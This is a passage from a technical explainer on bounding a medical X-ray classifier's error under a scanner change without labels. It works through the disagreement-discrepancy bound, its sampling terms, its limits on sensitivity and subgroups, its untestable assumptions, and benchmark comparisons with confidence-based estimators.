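The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and its size depends on how much a single image can change the total. A target image adds 1 to the count if the critic disagrees with the classifier and 0 if it doesn't, a range of 1. In a two-class problem, a source image adds 1 if the critic repeats a mistake of the classifier, subtracts 1 if the critic contradicts a correct answer, and otherwise adds 0. That is a range of 2. The inequality squares the ranges, which is where the 4 comes from, and the term can also be written as

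√[ (ln(1/δ) / 2) × (4/n_S + 1/n_T) ].

Collecting more target images shrinks only one of the two fractions. The inequality also assumes that the images are independent. Five films of the same patient provide less information than films of five patients, so the hospital should count patients rather than films, or use one film from each patient.

The failure probability δ covers only bad luck in sampling. With δ = 0.01, the hospital can report 99% confidence in the bound, conditional on the critic's discrepancy being at least as large as that of the true labels. It can't claim unconditional 99% confidence that the classifier's error is below the bound, because the 1% doesn't include the chance that the condition is false.

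### The X-ray case

The classifier has an error of 6% on the hospital's 20,000 labeled source images. The hospital sets δ to 0.01 and trains a critic on other images. Suppose this critic disagrees with the classifier on 2% of the source images and 3% of the images from the new scanner. The measured discrepancy is then 0.01, or one percentage point.

With 20,000 target images, the sampling term is √[2.303 × (4/20,000 + 1/20,000)] ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%. The bound is about 6% + 1% + 2.4% = 9.4%, which is within the 10% tolerance. With 2,000 target images, the sampling term is 4.0% and the bound is about 11.0%, which exceeds the tolerance.

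| Target images | Days to collect | Sampling term | Bound | Favorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 4.0% | 11.0% | No |
| 5,240 | 13 | 3.0% | 10.0% | Just |
| 20,000 | 50 | 2.4% | 9.4% | Yes |
| Unlimited | | 2.1% | 9.1% | Yes |

The scanner, the classifier and the discrepancy are the same in every row, so a bound of 11.0% is not evidence that the error exceeds 10%. The hospital may just have too few images. But at 400 images a day, collecting 20,000 takes 50 days, not counting the additional images needed to train the critic. By then, some of the diagnoses that the bound was supposed to replace may have arrived.

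In the last row, the term stays at 2.1% even with unlimited target images, because the fraction 4/n_S doesn't shrink. If the measured discrepancy were 2 points instead of 1, the bound could never fall below about 10.1%, however many target images the hospital collected. Only the manufacturer could then lower it, by testing on more labeled source images. The term for a changed labeling function, λ, adds directly to the bound, so any value above 0.6 points would push the 9.4% bound past the tolerance.

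Dropping the sampling term would give the hospital 7% with any number of images, but the result would no longer be a conservative bound. Rosenfeld and Garg note this limitation, although dropping the term improved their predictions on average.

A sharper inequality is a more respectable way to save images. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each quantity and ignores how seldom the critic and the classifier disagree. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) points out that the resulting intervals do not adapt when the data vary little. The empirical Bernstein inequality, to which Maurer (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, gave improved constants, does adapt. In the form printed in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), it applies to n independent values between 0 and 1 with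 sample variance v. With probability at least 1 − δ, their true mean is below

sample mean + √[2v × ln(2/δ) / n] + 7 × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The hospital can apply this once to the source images, after rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1, and once to the target images, with a failure probability of 0.005 each time. For the 20,000 target images, the combined sampling term falls from 2.4% to about 1.3%, and the bound falls to 8.3%. For the 2,000 images, the term falls from 4.0% to about 2.8%, and the bound falls from 11.0% to 9.8%.

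With five days of images, the choice of inequality determines whether the bound is favorable. Both inequalities are valid, and the hospital can reasonably use the sharper one if it chooses it before seeing the data. If it computes both and cites the lower bound, it can no longer claim the stated 1%. Nor can it claim the 1% if it recomputes the bound every evening until it falls below 10%, because the theorem covers one calculation at a sample size fixed in advance. The betting paper also derives limits that stay valid whenever the user decides to stop, which would suit a hospital that wants to check daily.

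### How missed disease fits inside a favorable bound

Suppose now that the 9.4% bound is correct. The hospital still has to check its other requirement, a sensitivity of at least 80%. Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, an FDA statistician's paper on tests with yes-or-no results, writes overall accuracy as prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity. Turned around for errors, with p for the prevalence in the target data,

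total error = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate.

The miss rate is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier clears, or 1 minus the sensitivity. Total error is the sum of p × miss rate and (1 − p) × false-positive rate, where p is the prevalence of disease. Neither term can be negative, so if total error is at most U, the miss rate is at most U/p. For the X-ray classifier, this limit is 9.4% / 8% = 117.5%. Because the limit is above 100%, the bound doesn't rule out that the classifier misses every diseased patient.

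Such a complete failure is unlikely, but the bound also allows a larger drop than the fall to 60% considered earlier. If sensitivity fell to 50% with specificity unchanged, misses would account for 8% × 50% = 4% of all images and false alarms for the same 5.2%. Total error would be 9.2%, still under the bound. Over the 50 days it takes to collect 20,000 images, the classifier would miss 640 more cases than it would at source performance.

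Total error can even fall while the classifier misses more patients with the disease. If the new scanner makes all lungs look clearer, the classifier will flag fewer patients, both with and without the disease. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%, total error would be about 5.8%, slightly better than on the source data. Even a perfect count of all errors would show an improvement, so a tighter bound on total error doesn't solve this problem.

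To guarantee 80% sensitivity through U/p, the hospital would need a bound of 1.6% or lower. The classifier's source error is already 6%, and the sampling term with 20,000 target images is larger than 1.6% by itself. Dividing by p also requires the prevalence among the new scanner's patients, which the hospital doesn't know without labels. A lower prevalence would make the limit even weaker.

Regulatory statisticians have long warned about overall accuracy. Biswas compares two tests in a population with 20% prevalence, one with 5% sensitivity and 95% specificity and the other with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity. Both are right 77% of the time, although the first is useless because it flags sick and healthy people equally often. Biswas concludes that overall accuracy is "not acceptable" for evaluating a diagnostic test. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies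 Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) lists pairs of sensitivity and specificity among the appropriate measures, along with confidence intervals. The guidance is nonbinding and concerns applications for authorization, but a manufacturer authorized on those measures would have trouble explaining why a limit on total error alone should be enough after a shift.

### Errors concentrated in a subgroup

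The same division applies to any group of patients. If a subgroup makes up a share w of the target images, it contributes w times its error rate to the total error, so its error rate is at most U/w. For a subgroup that makes up 15% of the images, the limit is 9.4% / 15%, or about 63%. Even if the classifier kept its 6% error rate on everyone else, the subgroup's error rate could reach about 29% before the total reached 9.4%.

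The bound can hold even if the error is high during one stretch of time, just as it can when the error is high in one subgroup. If the hospital collects images for 50 days, the last ten days are a fifth of the sample. Because the bound limits only the average over the whole period, the error could stay at 6% for 40 days and then jump to 23% without violating it. A longer collection therefore reduces the sampling term but makes the bound less informative about the classifier's current error.

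When the records identify the subgroup, the hospital can compute a separate bound for it, with its own source error, critic and discrepancy. A 15% subgroup has only 3,000 of the 20,000 source images and 3,000 of the 20,000 target images, so the sampling term rises from 2.4% to 6.2%. If the source error and discrepancy stay the same, the subgroup's bound is about 13.2%, which the hospital can't call favorable. The sharper inequality lowers it only to 11.2%.

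Waiting for more target images doesn't help much. Even with an unlimited number of them, 3,000 source images leave a Hoeffding term of 5.5% and a bound of 12.5%. Reducing the subgroup's Hoeffding term to the original 2.4% would take 20,000 subgroup images each from source and target. The hospital would have to collect 133,000 target images overall, which takes almost a year, and the manufacturer would have to find 17,000 more labeled cases from the subgroup. In general, keeping the Hoeffding term constant for a subgroup that makes up a share w of the images requires 1/w times as many images.

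Adding more subgroups loosens the bound less than the small size of each subgroup does. To keep an overall failure probability of 1% across ten subgroups, the hospital gives each a failure probability of 0.1%, which enlarges every Hoeffding term by about 22%. In the 15% subgroup, the term goes from 6.2% to 7.6%.

Each subgroup bound also needs its own version of the assumption, which is that the critic's discrepancy within that subgroup is at least as large as that of the true labels. Even if the assumption holds on average, it may not hold within a subgroup.

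The hospital can do all this only for groups it knows about. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the overall figures concealed. The labels used to build and test a medical model are often coarser than the real variety of patients. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports that algorithms that search images for unrecorded subgroups can expose such gaps, but checking what they find remains hard. Many techniques for protecting the worst-served group don't help, because they need groups that someone has recorded or can approximate (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026). A hospital can ask for separate bounds by age, sex and scanner and still miss a failure confined to patients with an unrecorded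 implant.

### Why sensitivity resists a bound of its own

The hospital cannot solve this problem by computing a separate bound for each class, such as the diseased patients. A subgroup bound requires identifying the subgroup's target images, and the hospital has no labels to show which images come from diseased patients.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined this obstacle in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for a related tool, classifiers that return a list of plausible labels instead of one answer. They wanted the list to include the correct label at a chosen rate within every class. They proved that labeled source data and unlimited unlabeled target data do not, in general, determine the thresholds for including a label. Their proof constructs two situations that produce identical observations but need different thresholds.

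We can build a similar pair for the X-rays. Suppose 800 of the new images show a faint haze, and the classifier labels them all healthy. If the haze comes from the scanner, the patients are healthy and the classifier is right about all of them. If it is an early sign of the disease, the classifier has missed 800 cases. The unlabeled images are the same either way. Collecting more of them would give a better estimate of how common the haze is, but would not show whether the scanner or the disease causes it.

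This result concerns unrestricted shifts, and Han and colleagues stress that guarantees are possible once an assumption ties the target data to the source data. But the hospital would need an assumption about the diseased class, and the critic assumption is about total error.

The hospital can partly get around this problem. It can't sort the new images by true class, but it can sort them by the classifier's answer, and every missed case is among the images the classifier cleared. The derivation doesn't require using all the images, so the hospital can compute a bound for the cleared ones alone. On the source data, the classifier cleared 17,520 images and was wrong about 160 of them, or 0.9%. Suppose it clears about 17,500 of the 20,000 new images, and a critic trained for this subset finds no discrepancy. With a Hoeffding term of 2.6%, the bound is 3.5%, which allows for about 610 missed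 cases. If the prevalence is still 8%, 1,600 patients have the disease, and the hospital can conclude only that sensitivity is at least 62%, which is below the 80% it promised.

The empirical Bernstein inequality gives a much tighter limit on this subset because errors in it are so rare. If the critic disagrees with the classifier on 1% of the cleared images in both data sets, the limit falls to about 311 missed cases, which puts sensitivity at 80.6% or higher, just above the required 80%. Ten more disagreements among the 17,500 new images would bring the guaranteed sensitivity below 80%. So would a drop in prevalence, since 311 misses among 1,200 diseased patients give a sensitivity of 74%. To rely on this route, the hospital would need 50 days, a known prevalence, an assumption specific to the cleared images, and a critic that finds almost no disagreements.

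### Estimates of sensitivity are not bounds

Other methods do estimate sensitivity from unlabeled images, but their estimates may be too high or too low and come with no guaranteed limit. Most start from the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. If a classifier is well calibrated, its answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and its average confidence equals its accuracy.

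Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to sensitivity and specificity in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They handle flagged and cleared images separately. One of their methods takes the share of correct answers in each group on the source data and adjusts it by the change in average confidence from the source to the target data. Multiplying the adjusted shares by the numbers of flagged and cleared images gives estimated counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, from which the other measures are calculated.

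On the source data, the invented classifier flags 2,480 images. Its decisions are correct for about 58% of the images it flags and 99.1% of those it clears. In the example, sensitivity then falls to 50% on the new scanner, where the classifier flags 1,840 images and clears 18,160. If its average confidence in each group stays the same, the method still assumes those two percentages. It therefore estimates about 1,068 detected and 166 missed cases, or a sensitivity of 87%. This is 37 points too high because the classifier's confidence does not fall with its sensitivity.

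Only experiments can show how often real shifts behave like this. Flühmann and colleagues trained classifiers for three chest conditions on each of three public X-ray collections and tested them on the other two. Their method, which treats flagged and cleared images separately, gave the best estimates overall. For plain accuracy, the average error across all methods was 0.7 points on familiar data and about 5 points on the other collections. The hospital's tolerance is only 4 points above its source error, so an estimate that is typically off by about 5 can't show whether the classifier is still within tolerance.

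They also created shifts on purpose. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on images where white bars at the sides usually accompanied the disease, then tested it on images where the bars were misleading. The estimates fell along with the real performance but stayed too high. In another, they varied the share of diseased patients from 5% to 95%, and all the methods did badly. That is a serious limitation if a replacement scanner is installed in a different department with sicker patients.

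Some of the error comes from calibration that treats all classes alike. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, and that a single correction for both can widen that gap. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence. It cut estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. Li and colleagues fit the corrections on labeled source data and expect them to carry over to the target data, which is again an assumption about the shift. The method in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) also relies on an assumption about the shift,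 since it is limited to covariate shift. It is designed for two-class models on tabular data.

An estimated sensitivity is still worth computing. If the hospital got an estimated sensitivity of 60% alongside its favorable bound of 9.4%, it would have good reason to distrust the classifier and start labeling at once. An estimate of 87% would deserve much less weight, because the classifier that misses half of its cases could also produce it.

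## The assumption that unlabeled data cannot check

The invented hospital's bound of 9.4% depends on the premise that the critic's disagreement discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labels. With h for the classifier, h′ for the critic and y* for the correct labels,

Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′).

The hospital has measured the right-hand side, which is one percentage point, but does not know the left-hand side, which is the rise in the classifier's error since the new scanner arrived.

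Rosenfeld and Garg need the premise to hold only for the classifier whose error they want to bound. They distinguish a weaker version, about the best possible linear critic, from the version their bound uses, about the critic that training finds. The gap between the two narrows with more images and better training. Whether the premise holds therefore depends partly on optimization, which the hospital can examine without labels, and partly on the disease, the scanner and the patients.

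### Whether the bound adds evidence

Rosenfeld and Garg remark that their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the sampling terms. The target error is the source error plus Δ(h, y*), so Δ(h, y*) is at most one point exactly when the error on the new scanner is at most 7%. When the hospital assumes that the critic's discrepancy is large enough, it is therefore assuming that the error is at most 7%. The remaining 2.4 points of the bound allow for unlucky samples. They also leave a little slack, because if the true error were 8%, the assumption would be false but the 9.4% bound would still hold.

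For a single shift, this reasoning is circular. Anyone who doubts that the error is low has just as much reason to doubt the assumption, so the calculation should not change their mind.

But the hospital may have grounds for the assumption before it knows the critic's discrepancy. If a thermometer shows 38°C, saying that it doesn't read too low is equivalent to saying that the patient's temperature is at most 38°C. The reading is still informative, because someone tested the thermometer beforehand and it could have shown 40°C. Likewise, the critic could have found a discrepancy of ten points, which would have made the bound 18.4%. How much a low discrepancy proves depends on how good the grounds were for trusting a critic on this kind of shift.

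One way to measure the strength of this evidence is to compare how often a critic finds so little disagreement after benign shifts and after harmful ones. If it does so after 60% of benign shifts and 10% of harmful ones, a low result multiplies the odds that the shift is benign by six, which raises a 50% probability to about 86%. But some harmful shifts may not affect the critic's discrepancy at all. A low result is equally common with and without that kind of harm, so a favorable bound is no evidence against it, even though the bound can be good evidence against other kinds.

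### The appeal to simplicity

Rosenfeld and Garg defend the assumption with a principle about simplicity. They argue that if the classifier would have a low error on the target data under every reasonably simple labeling rule that roughly matches the source labels, then it is more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complex.

They illustrate this with source points, drawn as circles and squares, that a straight line separates. The target points lie elsewhere and have no labels. A contorted boundary could fit all the source points and make the classifier wrong on every target point. A straight boundary that fits the source points makes it wrong on only about half of the target points, so their method guards against an error of 50%. In another arrangement, a straight boundary can make the classifier wrong on every target point, and the method correctly returns a bound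 of 100%. They add that if the correct labels were always the worst possible ones for the classifier, its accuracy after a shift would always be zero.

Some of this carries over to medicine. A new scanner doesn't change patients' lungs, and a dense tumor that casts a shadow on one machine will usually cast one on another. Radiologists can read films from a new machine without retraining, which suggests that some fairly simple rule works on both old and new machines.

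However, the principle measures simplicity in terms of the network's features, and a simple clinical fact may not be simple in those terms. For example, a new scanner might blur lesions smaller than five millimeters. If the network's task never required it to record a lesion's size or sharpness, no weighted sum of its features picks out the affected patients.

Medical labels also differ from the labels in most benchmarks. A chair in a painting is still labeled a chair, but a committee can redefine a disease, and its definition may combine the image with blood tests, age and symptoms. The label can then be a very complex function of the image alone. Of the eleven collections in Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, only the Camelyon tissue images were medical.

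The true rule can be mostly simple and still cause errors that the bound misses. A single exception covering 5% of the images could raise the classifier's error from 6% to 11%, and the bound will not reflect the exception if a linear critic cannot represent it.

Finally, "more likely" leaves the probability unspecified. If a simple truth were three times as likely as a complex one, the chance of a complex one would still be 25%, and the bound's 99% confidence does not account for that chance. The principle is a reasonable argument for expecting most scanner changes to be benign, but a much weaker one for relying on a classifier that clears patients by itself, where a missed case may never be discovered.

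### Identical images, different correct answers

Every method needs an assumption, however clever the method is. The example of haze that might come from the scanner or from the disease showed this for sensitivity, and a similar example shows it for total error. Two versions of the hospital could have the same classifier, the same 20,000 labeled source images and the same 20,000 unlabeled images from the new scanner. Among the new images, 1,000 show a faint pattern, and the classifier labels them all disease-free. In one version, the old definition of the disease still applies and the pattern is harmless, while in the other a new guideline counts the pattern as early disease.

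| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on the new images | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Error | 6% | 11% |
| Patients with the disease | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 55% |
| Label-free bound | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Does the bound hold? | Yes | No |

A label-free method computes its result from the classifier, the labeled source data and the unlabeled target data. All three are the same in both versions, so the result is the same too. If the method uses random numbers, each possible result has the same probability in both versions.

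Suppose a method is guaranteed to return a valid bound at least 99% of the time under either definition. Under the new definition, it must return 11% or more at least 99% of the time. It must then do the same under the old definition. The shift is benign there, but the method returns a favorable bound at most 1% of the time, which is too rarely to be useful.

If nothing restricts what the correct labels can be, the classifier could be wrong on every new image, so the only error bound that always holds is 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg agree that bounding error under shift is "fundamentally impossible without assumptions." They add that anyone who relies on a label-free estimate because it worked in past experiments implicitly assumes that the unknown conditions that made it work will hold again. A footnote traces the question of when to trust such a record to the philosopher David Hume.

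The covariate shift assumption rules out the new definition but doesn't limit the classifier's error on the new scanner. Suppose the scanner leaves a recognizable texture on every image, so that no new image matches any source image. A single fixed labeling rule can then give the source images their known labels and the new images any labels at all. Covariate shift holds under every such rule, so the error on the new images can be anything from 0% to 100%.

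Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved general results of this kind. They studied algorithms that receive labeled source data and unlabeled target data and have to learn a classifier for the target. They considered three assumptions:

- The two distributions of inputs are similar.
- Some classifier of the permitted kind has a low error on both source and target.
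- The shift is a covariate shift.

No algorithm is guaranteed to succeed if the distributions are not similar, or if no classifier does well on both, even when the other two assumptions hold. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the learned classifier can, with high probability, be wrong more than half the time even when covariate shift holds and the inputs are similar. Ben David and colleagues examined reweighting, which counts source cases more heavily if they resemble target cases. They found pairs of tasks that no algorithm can distinguish using the available data, where reweighting greatly improves results on one task and severely harms them on the other.

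These theorems are about learning a new classifier, so they don't apply directly to the hospital, which wants to check an old one. But they rely on the same kind of construction as the two hospitals, with identical data and opposite outcomes. The requirement that some classifier does well on both data sets reappears in the error bound as the term λ. Mishra and Liu justify setting λ to zero by saying that source and target share one labeling function "in most practical cases." A new disease definition is an exception, and ODD, their refinement of the bound, would also fail in that case. If the definition changes and the images do not, almost every target image resembles a source image, so ODD would discount most of the disagreement and the bound would stay close to the old error rate.

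Unlabeled data can still help once an assumption has narrowed the possibilities. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found settings where unlabeled target cases can make up most of the sample a learner needs. But they also proved that even under very strong assumptions, a learner can need ever larger samples as the range of possible inputs grows.

In July 2026, Han and colleagues proved a similar result for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels. They constructed two situations and showed that a label-free rule that reaches the required coverage for every class in both must return longer lists than necessary in one of them, just as a reliable bound must be needlessly high in the benign version of the hospital.

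An experiment on real loan records shows this limit. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) trained a simple model on loans from 2008 and monitored it on loans from the next ten years, using 1.37 million loans in all. Four label-free monitors tracked the inputs and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. When Solozobov flipped up to 25% of the repayment labels without changing the inputs, every metric stayed exactly the same in all ten years.

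Two further scenarios closely resembled the two hospitals. Solozobov added identical noise to three inputs in both, but flipped up to 20% of the labels in only one. For 2013, the index of input change was 1.944 in both scenarios, compared with 1.890 without tampering. The other metrics also matched between the two scenarios.

Solozobov rightly presents these results as a structural check, because a monitor that uses only inputs cannot respond to a change in labels. The experiment didn't include an error bound, but the same reasoning applies to one. It also applies to a remedy Solozobov suggests, watching for disagreement among several models. If the models are fixed and the distribution of inputs stays the same, their rate of disagreement also stays the same.

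### Whether training found a strong enough critic

Even without labels, the hospital can detect some failures of the assumption. The easiest to detect is a badly trained critic, which makes the bound "deceptively tighter," as Marchant and colleagues put it.

They also explain why even flawless training can fall short when there are three or more classes. An ideal critic, free to choose its answer for each kind of image, should disagree with the classifier on every kind that is more common in the target data than in the source data, because each such disagreement adds more to the discrepancy than it subtracts. Training uses Rosenfeld and Garg's loss as a smooth substitute for a count. With K classes, this loss leads the critic to agree with the classifier whenever an image's source frequency is more than K/(2K − 2) times its target frequency.

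With three classes, that fraction is 75%, so even a perfectly trained critic would leave out a kind of image that is 80% as common in the source data as in the target data, although it should add to the discrepancy. With ten classes, the fraction falls to about 56%, and the critic leaves out more. With two classes, it is 100%, so the flaw doesn't affect the X-ray classifier, but it would affect a product that sorts images into "normal," "urgent" and "other."

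Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic assigns to the classifier's own answer. Minimizing this loss pushes p toward zero and leaves the critic free to divide the remaining probability among the other classes. In almost 80% of test cases, the critic found a larger discrepancy with this loss than with the older one, which means the older loss had made the bound too low in those cases. The true error did not necessarily exceed the older bounds, since a bound can be lower than its method requires and still hold.

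A better loss does not guarantee that the assumption holds. Marchant and colleagues assume covariate shift throughout, and when the permitted failure rate was small, the bounds exceeded it with both losses. They also altered target images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. Their loss was more robust to these changes than the alternatives, but they concluded that the assumption behind the bound may not always hold in practice.

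The hospital can check its critic by searching for another permitted critic with a larger discrepancy on held-out images. Finding one would show that the original training missed the largest discrepancy. The hospital's bound is only 0.6 points below the tolerance, so a critic with a discrepancy of 1.7 points instead of 1 would raise the bound to about 10.1%, above the tolerance. It would make sense for someone with no stake in the result to do this search.

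Failing to find a better critic is much weaker evidence, because a better one may exist, and even the best linear critic may disagree with the classifier less than the correct labels do. The best critic is the same under the old and new definitions of the disease.

### Whether the network's own training hid the shift

Rosenfeld and Garg recognized in advance that their assumption is likely to fail on networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, such as DANN and CDAN. These methods try to make a network's features look alike for source and target data. They train a second network to tell the two apart and penalize the classifier's features when it succeeds.

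A critic with a large discrepancy could be used to tell target images from source images, by guessing "target" when the critic and classifier disagree and "source" when they agree. With equal numbers of each, a discrepancy of Δ makes this guess right (1 + Δ)/2 of the time, or 70% of the time when the discrepancy is 40 points. If training has pushed the accuracy of every such guess down to 51%, it has also limited every critic's discrepancy to two points, whatever the correct labels are. In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the bound did fail more often on networks trained this way when the critic used only the logits.

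The hospital can't check this assumption from the images, but it can ask the manufacturer how the network was built. A classifier that predates the new scanner cannot have learned specifically to hide how that scanner's images differ from older ones. The risk is greater if the manufacturer has since adapted the classifier with unlabeled images from the new scanner, or originally trained it to ignore differences between scanners. Software that restyles new images to resemble old ones raises a similar concern, because it may remove the differences a critic needs and leave the diagnostic information damaged.

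### What the validity score measures

A critic can also fail because it has too little information. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this by reducing the network's features to their principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. They kept all the components, then a quarter, then progressively fewer, down to 1/128. The bound fell as they removed components, eventually dropping below the true error on a large share of shifts.

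They noticed that with rich features, the critic's agreement with the classifier on source images quickly reached its maximum, while with very few components it rose slowly and unevenly. Their "validity score" quantifies this pattern by dividing the highest agreement by the sum of the agreement after the first round of training and the sizes of all later changes, up or down, until the maximum.

If agreement goes from 70% to 90% to 98%, the score is 0.98 / (0.70 + 0.20 + 0.08) = 1. If it rises from 60% to 80%, drops to 70% and then rises to 95%, the score is 0.95 / (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.25) ≈ 0.83. On the paper's benchmarks, the score correlated roughly linearly with the gap between the bound and the true error.

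The score has several weaknesses. It detects reversals but not slowness, since a slow but steady rise also scores 1. Rosenfeld and Garg describe it as the first measure they tried and expect that others could do much better. Someone also has to choose a threshold, and one that worked on photographs of objects may not work on X-rays. Above all, the score depends only on how training went, so it would be the same under the old and new disease definitions.

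Rosenfeld and Garg use the score to find smaller feature sets that give lower and more accurate estimates, though these are somewhat less reliable. The hospital needs a limit it can defend, so it should not use the score this way or treat a high score as a reason to lower a bound. A low score is still a good reason to distrust a favorable bound.

### What caused the shift

The most useful check may be the hospital's knowledge of what changed, rather than anything in the images. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a change of equipment as a change in the function that turns a patient's hidden condition into an image. A new scanner changes that function, a new referral policy changes the mix of patients, and a new guideline changes the correct labels. Each of these changes supports a different assumption about what has stayed the same.

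*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that identifying the cause of a shift from unlabeled images is generally difficult or impossible. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) seems to disagree, since it presents a framework that reliably sorts shifts into changes in disease prevalence, covariate shifts and mixtures of the two. The two claims are compatible if the possible causes are limited in advance. The framework has no category for a changed disease definition, so it could not identify one.

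Assuming the wrong cause of a shift can be worse than making no correction. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also fall because two database tables no longer match and the system fills in zeros for customers who listen as much as before. The recorded data can look the same in both cases.

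They compared two ways of estimating the model's performance without new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones, which suits cases where the mix of customers has changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and carries the old labels over, which suits cases where the data has been recorded wrongly. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines what share of cancellations the model catches with how often its warnings are right.

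| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity was recorded wrongly | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption about the cause was right. When both changes happened together, simply assuming that performance had not changed worked better than either method.

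After the recording fault, many of the zeros belonged to active customers. This changed the link between recorded activity and cancellation, although the link between real activity and cancellation stayed the same. A new scanner can cause a concept shift in the same way, by changing the link between image and disease while the disease and its link to the lungs stay the same.

Leest and colleagues use operating records to separate the causes. They identify from the records which database joins failed or which data were out of date, reproduce those faults in old labeled data, and reweight the result to match the new population. In tests on twelve public datasets with artificially missing values, the method's accuracy estimates were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. The datasets were tables rather than images, and the team knew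 which faults to correct because it had inserted them. When it corrected only some of four simultaneous faults, the estimates got worse.

Even good records can leave out the change that matters most. In a twelve-week demonstration on the subscription data, the method failed to detect a sharp drop in performance in week eight. The share of customers who canceled had nearly doubled from the week before, and Leest and colleagues could not establish why.

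The X-ray hospital has similar records. Image files normally list the scanner's maker, model and exposure settings, and the hospital knows when it installed the new machine. If it still has older scanners, it can check whether their images changed over the same period. If they did, that suggests a change in the patients or in some shared software. A change only in the new machine's images suggests that the equipment is the cause, as long as the old and new machines serve similar patients. The hospital can check this by comparing the patients' age, sex and referring department.

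If only prevalence has changed, and diseased and healthy patients each look as they did before, the hospital hardly needs a critic. The classifier still misses 10% of diseased patients and wrongly flags about 5.7% of healthy ones, so if prevalence rises from 8% to 20%, the total error rises from 6% to about 6.5%. This calculation would be wrong if the cause were a new scanner, which can change how each group looks.

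For a new scanner, the hospital can use the fact that a patient's condition doesn't depend on the machine. Suppose that 400 patients have images from both scanners, taken close together, and the classifier's answer differs for eight of them. The classifier can only have become wrong where its answer changed, so its error among these patients has risen by at most two points, before allowing for sampling. This check needs neither labels nor a critic. However, a second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, so the hospital would need a good reason to take one. Patients who already have both images may be sicker than most. The check also doesn't account for changes in who gets an X-ray.

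A new disease definition may not trigger a shift alarm, because the images can stay the same. But it makes the 6% source error out of date, since that error was measured under the old definition. If the patient records contain enough detail, the manufacturer can relabel the 20,000 source images under the new definition. Suppose that 1,000 of them show the newly relevant pattern and that the classifier cleared them all, which was correct under the old definition. Relabeling raises the source error to 11%, so the manufacturer can find that it exceeds the tolerance without training a critic.

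## What a record of past valid bounds is worth

Checking the critic and tracing the cause of a shift can expose some failures of the assumption, but not all. For the rest, a manufacturer may argue from experience that this bound probably holds, because researchers have computed such bounds on many shifts whose labels they had, and the bounds nearly always held.

Doctors often rely on arguments of this form when they prescribe drugs that worked in trials but whose mechanism nobody fully understands. A trial supports a prescription only if enough patients took part and they resemble the patient in question. Similarly, a record of bounds has to cover enough past shifts, and they have to resemble the current one. Rosenfeld and Garg write that the fact that their bounds held at the stated rate doesn't prove their assumption and "merely suggests that it is reasonable."

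### The 2023 benchmark

Rosenfeld and Garg drew their shifts from 11 public image collections. In some, networks trained on product photographs had to recognize the same kinds of objects in clip art. Other shifts went from computer renderings to real photographs, from older satellite images to newer ones, or from clean pictures to pictures with artificial fog. They trained networks in five ways, two of them domain-adversarial. For each network and shift, they computed the bound without target labels, using a failure probability of 1%, then used the labels to find the true error.

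For comparison, they ran four estimators based on the network's confidence. Average confidence uses the network's mean confidence as the accuracy estimate. Difference of confidences adjusts the source accuracy by the change in average confidence. Average thresholded confidence counts the images whose confidence exceeds a cutoff fitted on source data, and confidence optimal transport compares the predicted probabilities with the mix of source labels.

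Coverage is the share of error predictions that were at least as high as the true error. The gap is the average absolute difference between predicted and true error, and the shortfall is the average difference among the predictions that were too low.

| Method | Gap, ordinary features (points) | Shortfall, ordinary features (points) | Coverage, ordinary features | Coverage, domain-adversarial features |
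|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 11.8 | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 12.2 | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 8.4 | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 8.5 | 25.6% | 18.3% |
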